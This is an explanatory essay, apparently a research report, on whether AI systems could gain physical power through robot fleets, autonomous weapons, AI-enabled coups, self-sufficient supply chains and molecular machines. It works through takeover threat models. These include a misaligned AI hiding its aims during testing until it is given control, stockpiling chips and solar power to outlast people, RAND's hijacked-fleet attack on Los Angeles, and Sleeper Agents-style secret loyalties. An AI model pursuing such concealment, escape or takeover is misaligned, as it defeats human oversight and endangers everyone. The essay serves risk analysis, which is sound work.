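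Companies could reduce the problem by building plants close together, designing machines so that a robot can swap a whole faulty part, and using AI to guide less experienced technicians. Fivefold growth would also be enormous by historical standards. The problem makes an early pause likely, but it does not rule out an industrial explosion.

An industry can become far larger while the AI systems running it still depend on people. If output had grown 20-fold and people still did one task in 20, all production would stop when those people stopped working, and each of them would be needed for 20 times as much output as before.

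### How much warning would there be?

A build-up of this size would be impossible to hide. Satellite images would show factories as large as Tesla's under construction, gearbox makers would receive enormous orders, and utilities would need to build new power plants. Gearbox orders would be an especially useful early sign, since they would have to rise well before production of humanoid robots passed 500,000 a year.

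Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that output could reach several million humanoids a year about three years after a surge in demand. A fleet of one million that doubled every year would take ten years to reach a billion. After seven years it would still be only an eighth of that size, so a government that waited until robots were common before acting would have let most of the ten years pass. If costs fell as Forethought expects, the later doublings would take months.

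The signs would also be ambiguous, because companies would build the factories for profit, and an AI system that planned to turn against people later would want the same factories. Binder expects the early years to be good for many manual workers, because investors would compete for builders and factory staff. Voters would see higher wages along with higher prices, and few would want to stop the construction. Rival countries might respond by building faster, because when output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

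New software could make robots more useful with much less warning than new factories would give. A better model could improve many of the 5 million industrial robots already in place without anyone building another, so a count of robots sold would not show the change. Setting up an arm for a job now costs several times the price of the arm, and Binder thinks a sufficiently capable AI could do most of that engineering itself. The arms would still be bolted to the floor, and someone would have to supply them with tools and parts.

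## Captured robot fleets and automated armies

If an AI system could take over robots that people already own, it would not have to wait for new robot factories. Many of these machines get their software over the internet, so an intruder in one manufacturer's update system might reach all of that company's robots. People may also give AI systems control of machines on purpose, and armies at war have strong reasons to do so.

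### One fault in many machines

Robots of the same model run copies of the same program, so they share its flaws, and the manufacturer can change them all at once. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change their driver-assistance software, and sent the update over the air. Anyone able to send an update in Tesla's name could have changed the software in all those cars.

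An accident in July 2024 showed how quickly a shared fault can spread. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so computers that were offline during that time were unaffected. Technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Better software can also make robots more capable, as Perlo and colleagues expect, so a robot that is harmless when it leaves the factory may become dangerous later. Researchers have found serious security flaws in robots already on sale. These findings are part of what Alt and colleagues call a "comprehensive body of work" on the weaknesses of such systems.

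### RAND's robot attack on Los Angeles

In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what attackers could do with such fleets if they also had AGI. They warn that an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from directing a great many robots. Their threat table sorts the possible harm by attacker.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
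|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised groups | Threats against opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Hostile states | Threats against leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

The table has no separate row for a rogue AI, but elsewhere in the paper Vermeer and colleagues treat one as capable of the same large-scale attacks as a state.

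In the main scenario, robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Driverless vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. A million people live or work in the area at risk from blast, fire and chemicals. The attack damages a significant part of the country's refining capacity and disrupts a third of its container shipping. Repairs may be slow because robots have taken over much of the work and few trained people remain.

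Most of the destructive energy in this attack comes from the fuel and explosives. Delivery robots do not normally carry explosives, so someone would have to obtain and load them, which would give the police some chance to notice. The paper does not estimate how many machines the attack would need or how many people it would kill.

### How many robots an attacker could use

Vermeer and colleagues point out that the world's robots far outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff. But most of those robots could hardly hurt anyone. The figures below come from counts by Epoch AI, Counterpoint, Amazon and the International Federation of Robotics.

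| Machines | Number | Main limits in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million made in 2025 | Too small and weak to do much physical harm |
| Drones | about 16 million made in 2025 | Mostly small, with short flights, and switched off between them |
| Industrial robots | 5 million in operation | Mostly fixed in one place |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | more than 1 million | Confined to warehouse floors |
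| Humanoids | about 54,000 from January 2025 to September 2026 | Short battery life, unreliable hands |

There is roughly one humanoid robot for every 150,000 people, and an attacker could use only some of them at once. Suppose that 30 per cent run the vulnerable software, 60 per cent of those are online, and half of those have a charged battery. That leaves 9 per cent, or about 4,900 robots scattered across many countries. An AI that could break into several manufacturers would raise the 30 per cent figure. With ten million humanoids, the same percentages would give 900,000 usable robots, a much more serious threat.

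A captured humanoid would run for only a few hours before needing to recharge, and people can cut the power to its chargers. Even the best machines need a lot of help. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes a humanoid runner that can now keep up with the best human athletes, but it ran in its own lane on a pre-mapped track, with a support crew behind it in case something broke.

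Cars are more dangerous than humanoids because they are heavy and fast and there are millions of them. In Nice in 2016, one man in a lorry killed 86 people. To use invented numbers, if a malicious update reached two million cars and one in a hundred of them killed someone before their owners stopped driving, 20,000 people would die, about half as many as die on American roads in a year. The real share might be far lower, since a driver can usually brake. Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, but Waymo, the largest American operator, had only about 2,500 of them in late 2025.

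A captured fleet could cause a mass-casualty event, most plausibly with vehicles. It could not hold a city for long, because owners would switch off or destroy the remaining machines once they knew what was happening. Switching off or destroying them would be harder in a country that depended on robots for food deliveries and hospitals.

### Limits on what robots can do

RAND's paper arranges its proposed safeguards as a pyramid. The base is safe design, which includes software that takes a malfunctioning robot somewhere to wait for collection. Security against tampering and hacking is the next layer, and laws such as liability rules, compulsory standards and bans are at the top.

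Vermeer and colleagues mainly advise giving each robot only the hardware and software its job requires. They favour specialised machines because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. They worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI. They suggest banning such robots from some sensitive places or regulating them closely, and banning armed versions for all civilian uses. They concede that almost every such restriction would have an economic cost and be hard for inspectors to enforce.

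Limiting onboard computing is useful because a robot that depends on a distant data centre loses its intelligence when someone cuts the connection. But another of the paper's suggestions, blocking wireless signals from all but authorised sources, would push manufacturers to put more intelligence on board. The authorised channel is also a risk, because if officials could use it to steer or stop any robot, so could an attacker who captured it.

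The paper also suggests that robots receive updates only by cable, while parked at an authorised charging station. This would stop an attacker from changing a robot's software during a job, but a corrupted update from the manufacturer would still arrive through the cable. Sending each update to a small number of machines first would give more protection, as it would have in the CrowdStrike accident.

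### Weapons that choose their own targets

Vermeer and colleagues leave out robots that a hostile state builds for war. These robots can kill without modification, and both armies in Ukraine now use weapons that finish an attack without a pilot.

Usually, an operator picks a target and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both sides now do this routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that its successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko,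 an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says people still play a significant role in every system in use, above all in choosing the target.

Russia has used drones that choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026, about six of them flew into Zaporizhzhia without a radio link to an operator. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station, and the software looked for objects it was trained to recognise, probably propane tanks. One drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators found in the wreckage a minicomputer that sells for as little as $249. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from such an attack.

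Serhiy Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, says Ukraine detects dozens of these drones near Zaporizhzhia every day, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. He also said the drones attacking Kyiv on 2 December flew mostly on autonomous guidance because Ukraine was jamming satellite navigation and radio control. UA.News' *Kyiv is being shelled indiscriminately using the Shahed autonomous guidance system* does not make clear how many of them chose a target and how many flew to one that people had programmed. The American analyst Rob Lee says automatic target recognition still makes many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*.

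Ground robots are further behind. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a Ukrainian mission in August in which robots with AI navigation took 17 hours to complete a route. The manufacturer, Tencore, calls it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. But the company is still developing robots that can keep moving without an operator, communications or satellite navigation, a capability most of its customers' missions would require.

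Since the 1990s, Israel has sold a drone called Harpy that searches an area for radar signals and dives at the source. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator, though the panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone that way. No treaty specifically covers such weapons. The 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons planned to discuss in November 2026 whether to start negotiating one.

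These weapons give an AI less physical leverage than the word "autonomous" suggests. The program in a Zaporizhzhia drone recognises a few kinds of object but cannot plan a campaign, and people have to build, arm and launch the drone. A more capable AI would gain leverage over such weapons if it controlled the software that trains them or assigns their missions. Nobody can hijack or recall a drone in flight if it has no radio link. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. That would matter more than better steering, because software would then choose the missions.

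### Soldiers who can refuse

Autonomous weapons could also change who can seize a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that rulers and plotters have always needed the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers, who could refuse. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops into the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

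A president in Yoon's position would not need the soldiers' consent if machines replaced them. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A government could build AI systems that obey its leader alone. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden until the army depended on them. Or a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

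Secret loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But those models were much simpler than a system that could keep a political plot secret for years.

Coup plotters would not need to automate a whole army. A few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units stayed in their barracks, so automated forces near the capital could matter more than thousands of drones at a distant front. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems that refuse to help with coups, independent checks for secret loyalties, and shared control of military systems so that no small group commands enough of them to take over.

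Soldiers' ability to refuse orders may provide only limited protection. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government used other units and crushed the protests. Replacing soldiers with robots would still remove a check that is useful even though it sometimes fails.

Obedient troops may also not be enough to govern a country. In March 1920 soldiers under Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin, and the regular army would not fight them. But civil servants refused to cooperate, millions of workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. Armed robots could threaten strikers but not do their jobs. This objection will weaken as AI takes over office work, since a government that runs its ministries with software needs the cooperation of fewer officials.

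Automated forces also depend on engineers, mechanics and munitions workers. Any of them could refuse to do their work, but like other factory workers, they may not know what it is for.

An AI trained to refuse illegal orders could in principle do so more reliably than a frightened conscript, but commanders may not want such a weapon. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department responded by treating the company as a supply-chain risk. The strongest objection to the argument, for now, is that no army is close to automating its troops. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes a specialist who expects drones to need operators even in the medium term. That leaves time to decide who will control automated forces.

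### Seizing machines or receiving them

An AI that controls robots does not have to persuade people to act for it. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami's airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. Using a robot would have removed the need to persuade him, but the truck still would not have arrived.

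To seize a large fleet, an AI would have to find flaws in many different systems, exploit them before anyone noticed, and keep control while owners and manufacturers tried to get their machines back. It would also need power and repairs from people who now knew they were under attack. Recent models can break into well-defended test networks, but nobody has shown that an AI can take over a large fleet and keep it.

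An AI needs far less technical skill if owners give it control of their machines than if it has to seize them. It has to be useful enough for people to put it in charge. If its aims differ from theirs, it also has to hide this during testing and for as long as it depends on their trust. The owners then supply the passwords, fuel and ammunition, and the AI's orders look legitimate. Military competition could speed up this handover, because an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

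A coup could hand machines to a misaligned AI in the same way. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it easy for a misaligned AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use other people to control them. A plotter who had removed every soldier able to refuse him would have nobody left to send against the machines if they stopped obeying. He could still cut off their fuel and spare parts if the people who supplied them sided with him.

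## Keeping AI running without people

Whoever supplies a machine's fuel and spare parts has some power over the AI that controls it. An AI system could escape that power only if machines did the suppliers' work too. Kyle Munkittrick thought this so unlikely that he believed an AI that wiped out humanity would cut off its own electricity. In 2026 two people who follow the technology closely forecast when machines might do this work, and their median dates are at least forty years apart.

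### Cotra's test

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines AI as self-sufficient only if the systems, together with the chips, industry and robots that support them, could keep making copies indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

The test's result depends on what companies have installed as well as on how capable the AI is. Suppose a model could maintain a power station through robots, but people still do the work because nobody has bought the robots. If those people died, the model would have to get robots built and working before the grid failed. Cotra thinks it might struggle, though it might also find a creative solution. She likes the test partly because it depends on installation. She doubts that AI companies and their suppliers would take more than a couple of years to automate their own operations once they could, because they are lightly regulated and adopt new technology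 quickly.

To pass, the AI systems would first have to repair and eventually replace the equipment that keeps them running. They could begin to multiply by shrinking their own software so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would need new chips, buildings and power stations.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out three thresholds that apply to any sector of the economy. They can be written in terms of *Y*(*H*, *A*), the output of people *H* and AI systems *A* together. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce any output without people, however slowly (*Y*(0, *A*) > 0). It reaches parity when removing the AI would cut output more than removing the people (*Y*(0, *A*) > *Y*(*H*, 0)). It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output (*Y*(0, *A*) > *Y*(*H*, *A*)),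 as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a computer.

| Stage | People and AI together | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 40 |
| Parity | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 10 |

Farming has not reached adequacy. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, but they would fall to nothing without people, because the tractors would stand idle.

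She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, their equipment and the power stations. She thinks research is very close to adequacy. Today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks without human help, but she would not be totally shocked if they had already reached adequacy. She expects adequacy in the next couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year.

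Production comes later because it requires machines in many places. It also requires skills in mining, electrical engineering and chip-making that current models would need a lot of data to learn. Cotra argues that models produced by superhuman AI researchers could learn these skills from far fewer examples. Most of the remaining work would then be building enough machines and putting them where they are needed.

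Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficiency, but equipment also wears out. If unattended factories made *p* chips a year and a share *d* of all chips failed each year, the stock would settle at *p*/*d*. Ten thousand new chips a year, with 9 per cent failing, would sustain a stock of about 110,000. An industry with low output could therefore support a small AI population, as long as it could also replace its own machines.

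### Electricity without operators

A nuclear power station employs several hundred people, and about 120,000 Americans install and repair power lines. But many hydroelectric dams have nobody on site, because engineers control them remotely.

The most detailed estimate of what would happen without these people comes from a humorous column, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* SDStaff Una wrote it in answer to a reader's question soon after the North American blackout of August 2003, drawing on many months spent in power-station control rooms.

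| Power station | Likely time unattended | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | Fuel bunkers run low, and a critical alarm needs a response every one to three hours |
| Gas | One to three days | Pipeline pressure falls |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault occurs that operators must deal with |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment breaks |

The grid would fail before many of the stations did, because losing a few stations can bring down the rest. SDStaff Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. RMI, an American energy research organisation, also expects fossil-fuel stations to shut down within a day. Nobody has tested either estimate. Coal's share of American electricity has fallen from about half when Una wrote to less than a fifth now, but gas has replaced much of it, and most solar and wind farms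 disconnect by design when the grid around them collapses.

The column also considers a slower disaster, in which operators have some warning. They would cut off the worst-affected areas, divide the grid into islands, disable non-critical alarms and ignore many safety and emissions problems. Hydroelectric stations could then run until an essential part wore out. Nuclear stations could run for perhaps a year or more before they needed refuelling. Coal stations, with 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand, could last six months or longer at reduced output.

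An AI that already controlled the grid could do much of this remotely. During the 2003 blackout, operators kept an island of the grid, nearly 6,000 megawatts, running in western New York and later used it to restart the rest of the system. An AI that could do the same might have months to prepare replacements for the missing workers. Without that control, it might have only a day, plus however long the fuel at its data centres lasted. Backup generators at data centres often have enough fuel for more than 24 to 48 hours, according to Practical Engineering (2022).

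### Servers that nobody repairs

Computers need less attention than power stations. In June 2018, Microsoft put a sealed steel tube with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, according to its *Project Natick*. Sea water carried away the heat, and nobody went inside for two years. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports that only eight servers failed, an eighth of the rate in a comparison group on land. The engineers suspected that the servers lasted because the tube contained dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and because nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. Microsoft said the plan for such sites was to switch off the few servers that failed early and replace everything about every five years.

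The tube still got its power from the Orkney grid, which people maintained. It drew 240 kilowatts, enough for about two racks of recent AI chips.

AI chips run hotter and fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, according to the company's 2024 paper on the model. That rate is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips failing each year. Software handled most interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times, though technicians presumably still replaced faulty parts.

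The next table shows the share of servers or chips that would still work if nobody repaired any and the failure rate stayed constant.

| Yearly failure rate | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about the rate on the seabed) | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 4% (about the rate for the servers on land) | 92% | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| 9% (Meta's AI chips) | 83% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

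The failure rates would probably rise as the hardware aged, although some of Meta's faults may have been temporary. Cooling failure is a more immediate danger. Many AI data centres pump liquid past their chips, and technicians have to change filters, treat the water and fix leaks. One failed pump could stop thousands of working chips. If power and cooling continued, the chips would probably last for years.

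### Chip plants, lithography machines and mines

Making new chips is much harder than keeping old ones running. In a modern plant, overhead carriers move silicon wafers from machine to machine through roughly a thousand steps, which take about three months. People install, clean and repair the machines and find out why a batch has gone wrong, but they seldom touch a wafer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees.

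A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. These extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines each contain more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. ASML employs over 40,000 people, some of whom work at customers' plants to keep the machines running. It sells only about 50 of these machines a year, and technicians assemble them largely by hand. A company has little reason to automate the assembly of so few machines, so this part of the supply chain may be among the last to do without people.

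The supply of materials also depends on a few places. Mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, provide most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the area and stopped production for about two weeks, until workers restored power and cleared the site.

Some mining and transport is already highly automated. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless lorries and trains at its iron-ore mines in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Thousands of its employees still work in the region, many of them maintaining equipment. Driverless lorries also carry freight on some roads in Texas. But cargo ships still have crews, and dockers usually secure containers by hand. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how automated the whole supply chain is.

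### Two forecasts

Asterisk published a debate in 2026 between Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in January that it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance it will never happen.

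Lee relies largely on his experience of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed any major technical breakthrough, and suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. He would therefore expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities to a fleet of 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

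Cotra thinks humanoids are not very useful today mainly because the AI that controls them is not good enough. On this view, many robot bodies would already exist when better AI arrived, and forecasters could extrapolate production as they do for solar panels. Lee agrees that production is predictable once it is growing quickly. But a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying, even if it were cheap to make.

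Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production is already growing quickly, but from very small numbers. Most current humanoids can do little useful work, so this growth does not yet resolve Lee's doubts about hands and durability.

Cotra and Lee also make different assumptions about who does the engineering. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she expects AI that beats the best human experts at any task they could do remotely on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. Such systems could use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two those robots might run the chip factories and gather the raw materials. Lee's examples all come from companies that relied on human engineers, so they would be a poor guide to how fast superhuman ones would work. But even a superhuman engineer has to wait for some tests. Showing that a robot can run for 10,000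 hours without a major repair takes almost 14 months of continuous operation, unless the engineer finds a reliable way to speed up the wear.

### Knowledge that is not in the manuals

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. He reasons that thousands of specialists would take with them knowledge such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

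Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on much of this tacit knowledge, because automating such work is profitable. She adds that more capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that the profits would be large. He says the routine jobs in a chip plant are probably automated already, and replacing the remaining staff might not make the plant run much faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build new plants in the United States. Cotra says TSMC is also not expanding quickly enough to meet the demand she expects.

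In 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first advanced plant in Arizona, citing a shortage of workers skilled in installing the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. It later reported that the plant's yields, the share of chips that work, were comparable to those in Taiwan. Money and designs were evidently not enough, as Lee would expect, but the company's experienced staff passed on the knowledge within a few years. AI systems that outlived humanity would have to rely on what they had recorded or learned beforehand.

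### How many people AI depends on now

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. Lee did not dispute the figure, but neither of them has counted the people involved.

In 2010 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed that maintaining technological civilisation as a whole would take a minimum of between 100 million and one billion people, as Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) reports. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. According to Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he also pointed out that a niche with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, and needs people to teach them. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* says there is no reason to think a billion would be too few.

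Stross's figures are probably too high for AI. His society also has to feed people, care for them and bring up children. AI systems can copy an expert instead of training 20 a year, at least where the expertise is in software.

Lee stresses that the remaining manual work is scattered around the world. People climb telephone poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect cables, and if a factory needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He thinks a society where an AI made every important decision and directed workers through cameras and earpieces would still need tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots.

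A rough calculation suggests a number between theirs. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. If AI depended on 50,000 mines, power stations, factories and ports, and each needed only one person on duty at all times, they would need about 210,000 people in total. The number of sites is invented, but there would have to be millions of them for this level of staffing to require tens of millions of people.

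The number of people needed to keep AI running is important because an AI could more easily coerce or recruit a small workforce. Cotra says that once thousands or hundreds of people are enough, a few willing defectors seriously increase the concern about takeover. The workers in such a small workforce would also have much more bargaining power than any individual worker has today, provided they could act together.

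### Could an AI start small?

These estimates mostly assume that AI keeps running at roughly its present scale. AI systems that had lost their human workers might first abandon most of the world's infrastructure and keep a single site running with salvaged chips, solar panels and a few robots. They could prepare by stockpiling parts and building their own power supply. AI companies already do this, so it would look like ordinary business.

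Supplying power would be manageable. RMI thinks a well-designed local grid with solar panels, wind turbines and storage could run with little human control. In a sunny place, supplying one megawatt around the clock takes about five megawatts of solar panels, or 10,000 panels of 500 watts each, and roughly four container-sized batteries for the night. One megawatt would run about 700 AI chips of the kind Meta used, including their cooling. A cloudy week would require more batteries or a temporary shutdown.

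A stockpile of chips could also last a long time. If an AI collected *S* chips, needed *M* to keep operating and lost a share *d* of the remaining chips every year, it could continue for ln(*S*/*M*) / −ln(1 − *d*) years. With 100,000 chips and a minimum of 1,000, it could run for about 49 years if it lost 9 per cent a year, or almost 13 if it lost 30 per cent. Munkittrick's machine could therefore keep running after its makers died if it had prepared such a site.

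Robots are the weakest part of the plan. Suppose the site has 10,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day and breaking down every 100 working hours, or 73 times a year. If other robots could fix 95 per cent of the breakdowns, fewer than 300 robots would still be working after a year. The robots would have to fix 99.9 per cent of breakdowns to keep half of them working for nine and a half years. They could take parts from broken machines for a while, but many robots would need the same part.

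Rebuilding a chip industry would be harder still. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment and materials from suppliers. The Nvidia chips that trained Llama 3 have 80 billion transistors each. An AI with decades to spare could work its way up through the many levels of technology in between, or design something simpler. Nobody knows how small a chip industry could be and still make chips good enough to run advanced AI.

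*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) concluded that AI could take more than a century to become completely self-sustaining at current levels of technology, although human help could greatly shorten that time. This estimate is weak evidence, because Yamakawa asked chatbots to rate the difficulty of 21 necessary technologies and did not model the industries involved.

It is therefore much more plausible that an AI at a small site could survive for years without people than that it could multiply. To pass Cotra's test, it would still need robots that could almost always repair each other and a way to make new chips before the old ones ran out.

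### What researchers could measure

Cotra wants a detailed map of AI production that shows how many people, machines and power stations support it, and how many of those people could die without affecting it. Yearly updates would show whether AI production was coming to need fewer people. The map should record workers' skills as well as their numbers, since a novice following instructions through an earpiece could replace a porter far more easily than they could replace someone who repairs lithography machines.

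To test how long equipment runs unattended, companies could keep everyone out of a data centre, or part of a chip plant, for a fixed period and record each time they had to send someone in. Robot makers could publish how many hours their machines run between breakdowns and what share of repairs other robots complete. To test how much tacit knowledge matters, researchers could give an AI robots and the manuals for an unfamiliar machine, then time how long it takes to get good output without asking people who know the machine.

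Cotra and Lee agree that robots' abilities and numbers are worth watching, and Lee also wants to track cost and ease of repair. Cotra would like a graph of how robotic hands improve. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Rapid growth in the number of such robots would therefore move him towards her view. They disagree about specialised machines. Cotra sees any robot that takes over a human task in the chain as a sign of progress. If automation spread quickly but manufacturers made few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people were still essential alongside the specialised machines.

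Such measurements would also matter to governments that chose to delay AI's self-sufficiency, because they would first have to know which human jobs AI systems could least do without. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might choose such a delay to keep its bargaining power, but warns that this could make it harder to resolve a conflict with AI systems that act to preserve themselves.

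## Molecular machines as a way around robots

Robots multiply slowly because each one is a large machine that other large machines have to build. Some writers think a far more capable AI could skip robot factories by designing bacteria-sized machines that build copies of themselves from common elements. Huge numbers of these machines might then make whatever the AI needed, including power stations and computers. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines that AI systems might eventually run inside such machines.

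Forethought treats molecular machines as the last stage of an industrial explosion and uses the growth of living things to estimate its top speed. Some bacteria populations double in hours, but bacteria may be too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought therefore takes a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit.

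A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If a machine of that weight and its copies doubled in number once a day, there would be a tonne of them after about 60 doublings, or two months. Sunlight would then become the limit. Average sunlight is about 200 watts per square metre. If the machines turned a tenth of it into material that stores as much energy as dry wood, each square metre would yield roughly 90 grams a day, and making a thousand tonnes a day would take about 12 square kilometres.

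### Drexler's molecular manufacturing

The idea comes from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and chemists steer the result by choosing the ingredients and conditions. Drexler proposed in 1981 that a machine could instead carry a reactive molecule to one chosen spot. The molecule would bond there, the machine's tip would pull away, and the next molecule would follow. He named such devices "assemblers" in 1986 and analysed them in detail in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, according to *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

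He expected these machines to be very productive because a part a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often. A factory made of such parts could therefore process its own weight in material far sooner than one made of larger parts.

Drexler's later design is a factory that fits on a desk. Its smallest devices join molecules into tiny parts, and larger devices assemble those parts into bigger ones, until the product is large enough to hold. The product could be another factory. This design has no free-living replicators, which most stories of an AI takeover by nanotechnology depend on.

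### Yudkowsky's scenario

Yudkowsky's best-known version appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI orders custom-made proteins from a commercial laboratory and gets an unwitting person to mix them. The proteins form a primitive factory, which builds tougher machines that live on sunlight and air. These machines spread around the world and kill everyone at once. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical investigation of the scenario, observes that some people worried about extinction use it to explain how an AI would make sure of killing everyone.

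The scenario removes most of the obstacles an AI faces with robots. The AI needs one helper for a short time, and its own machines replace human industry before anyone notices. Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligent AI would do at least this well, but that holds only if the plan would work.

The scenario requires that such molecular machines be physically possible, that an AI can design them mostly by calculation, and that it can get them built with few experiments. Someone could be confident of the physics and still doubt the scenario. To use invented figures, if the chances were 90, 50 and 20 per cent, each assuming the ones before, the plan would have a 9 per cent chance of being feasible. People who defend the scenario often give evidence for the physics and then treat the whole plan as plausible.

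### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were impossible. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) contains the letters in which Smalley and Drexler argued about it. Smalley had earlier argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to hold all the atoms involved in a reaction and control it, but that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go.

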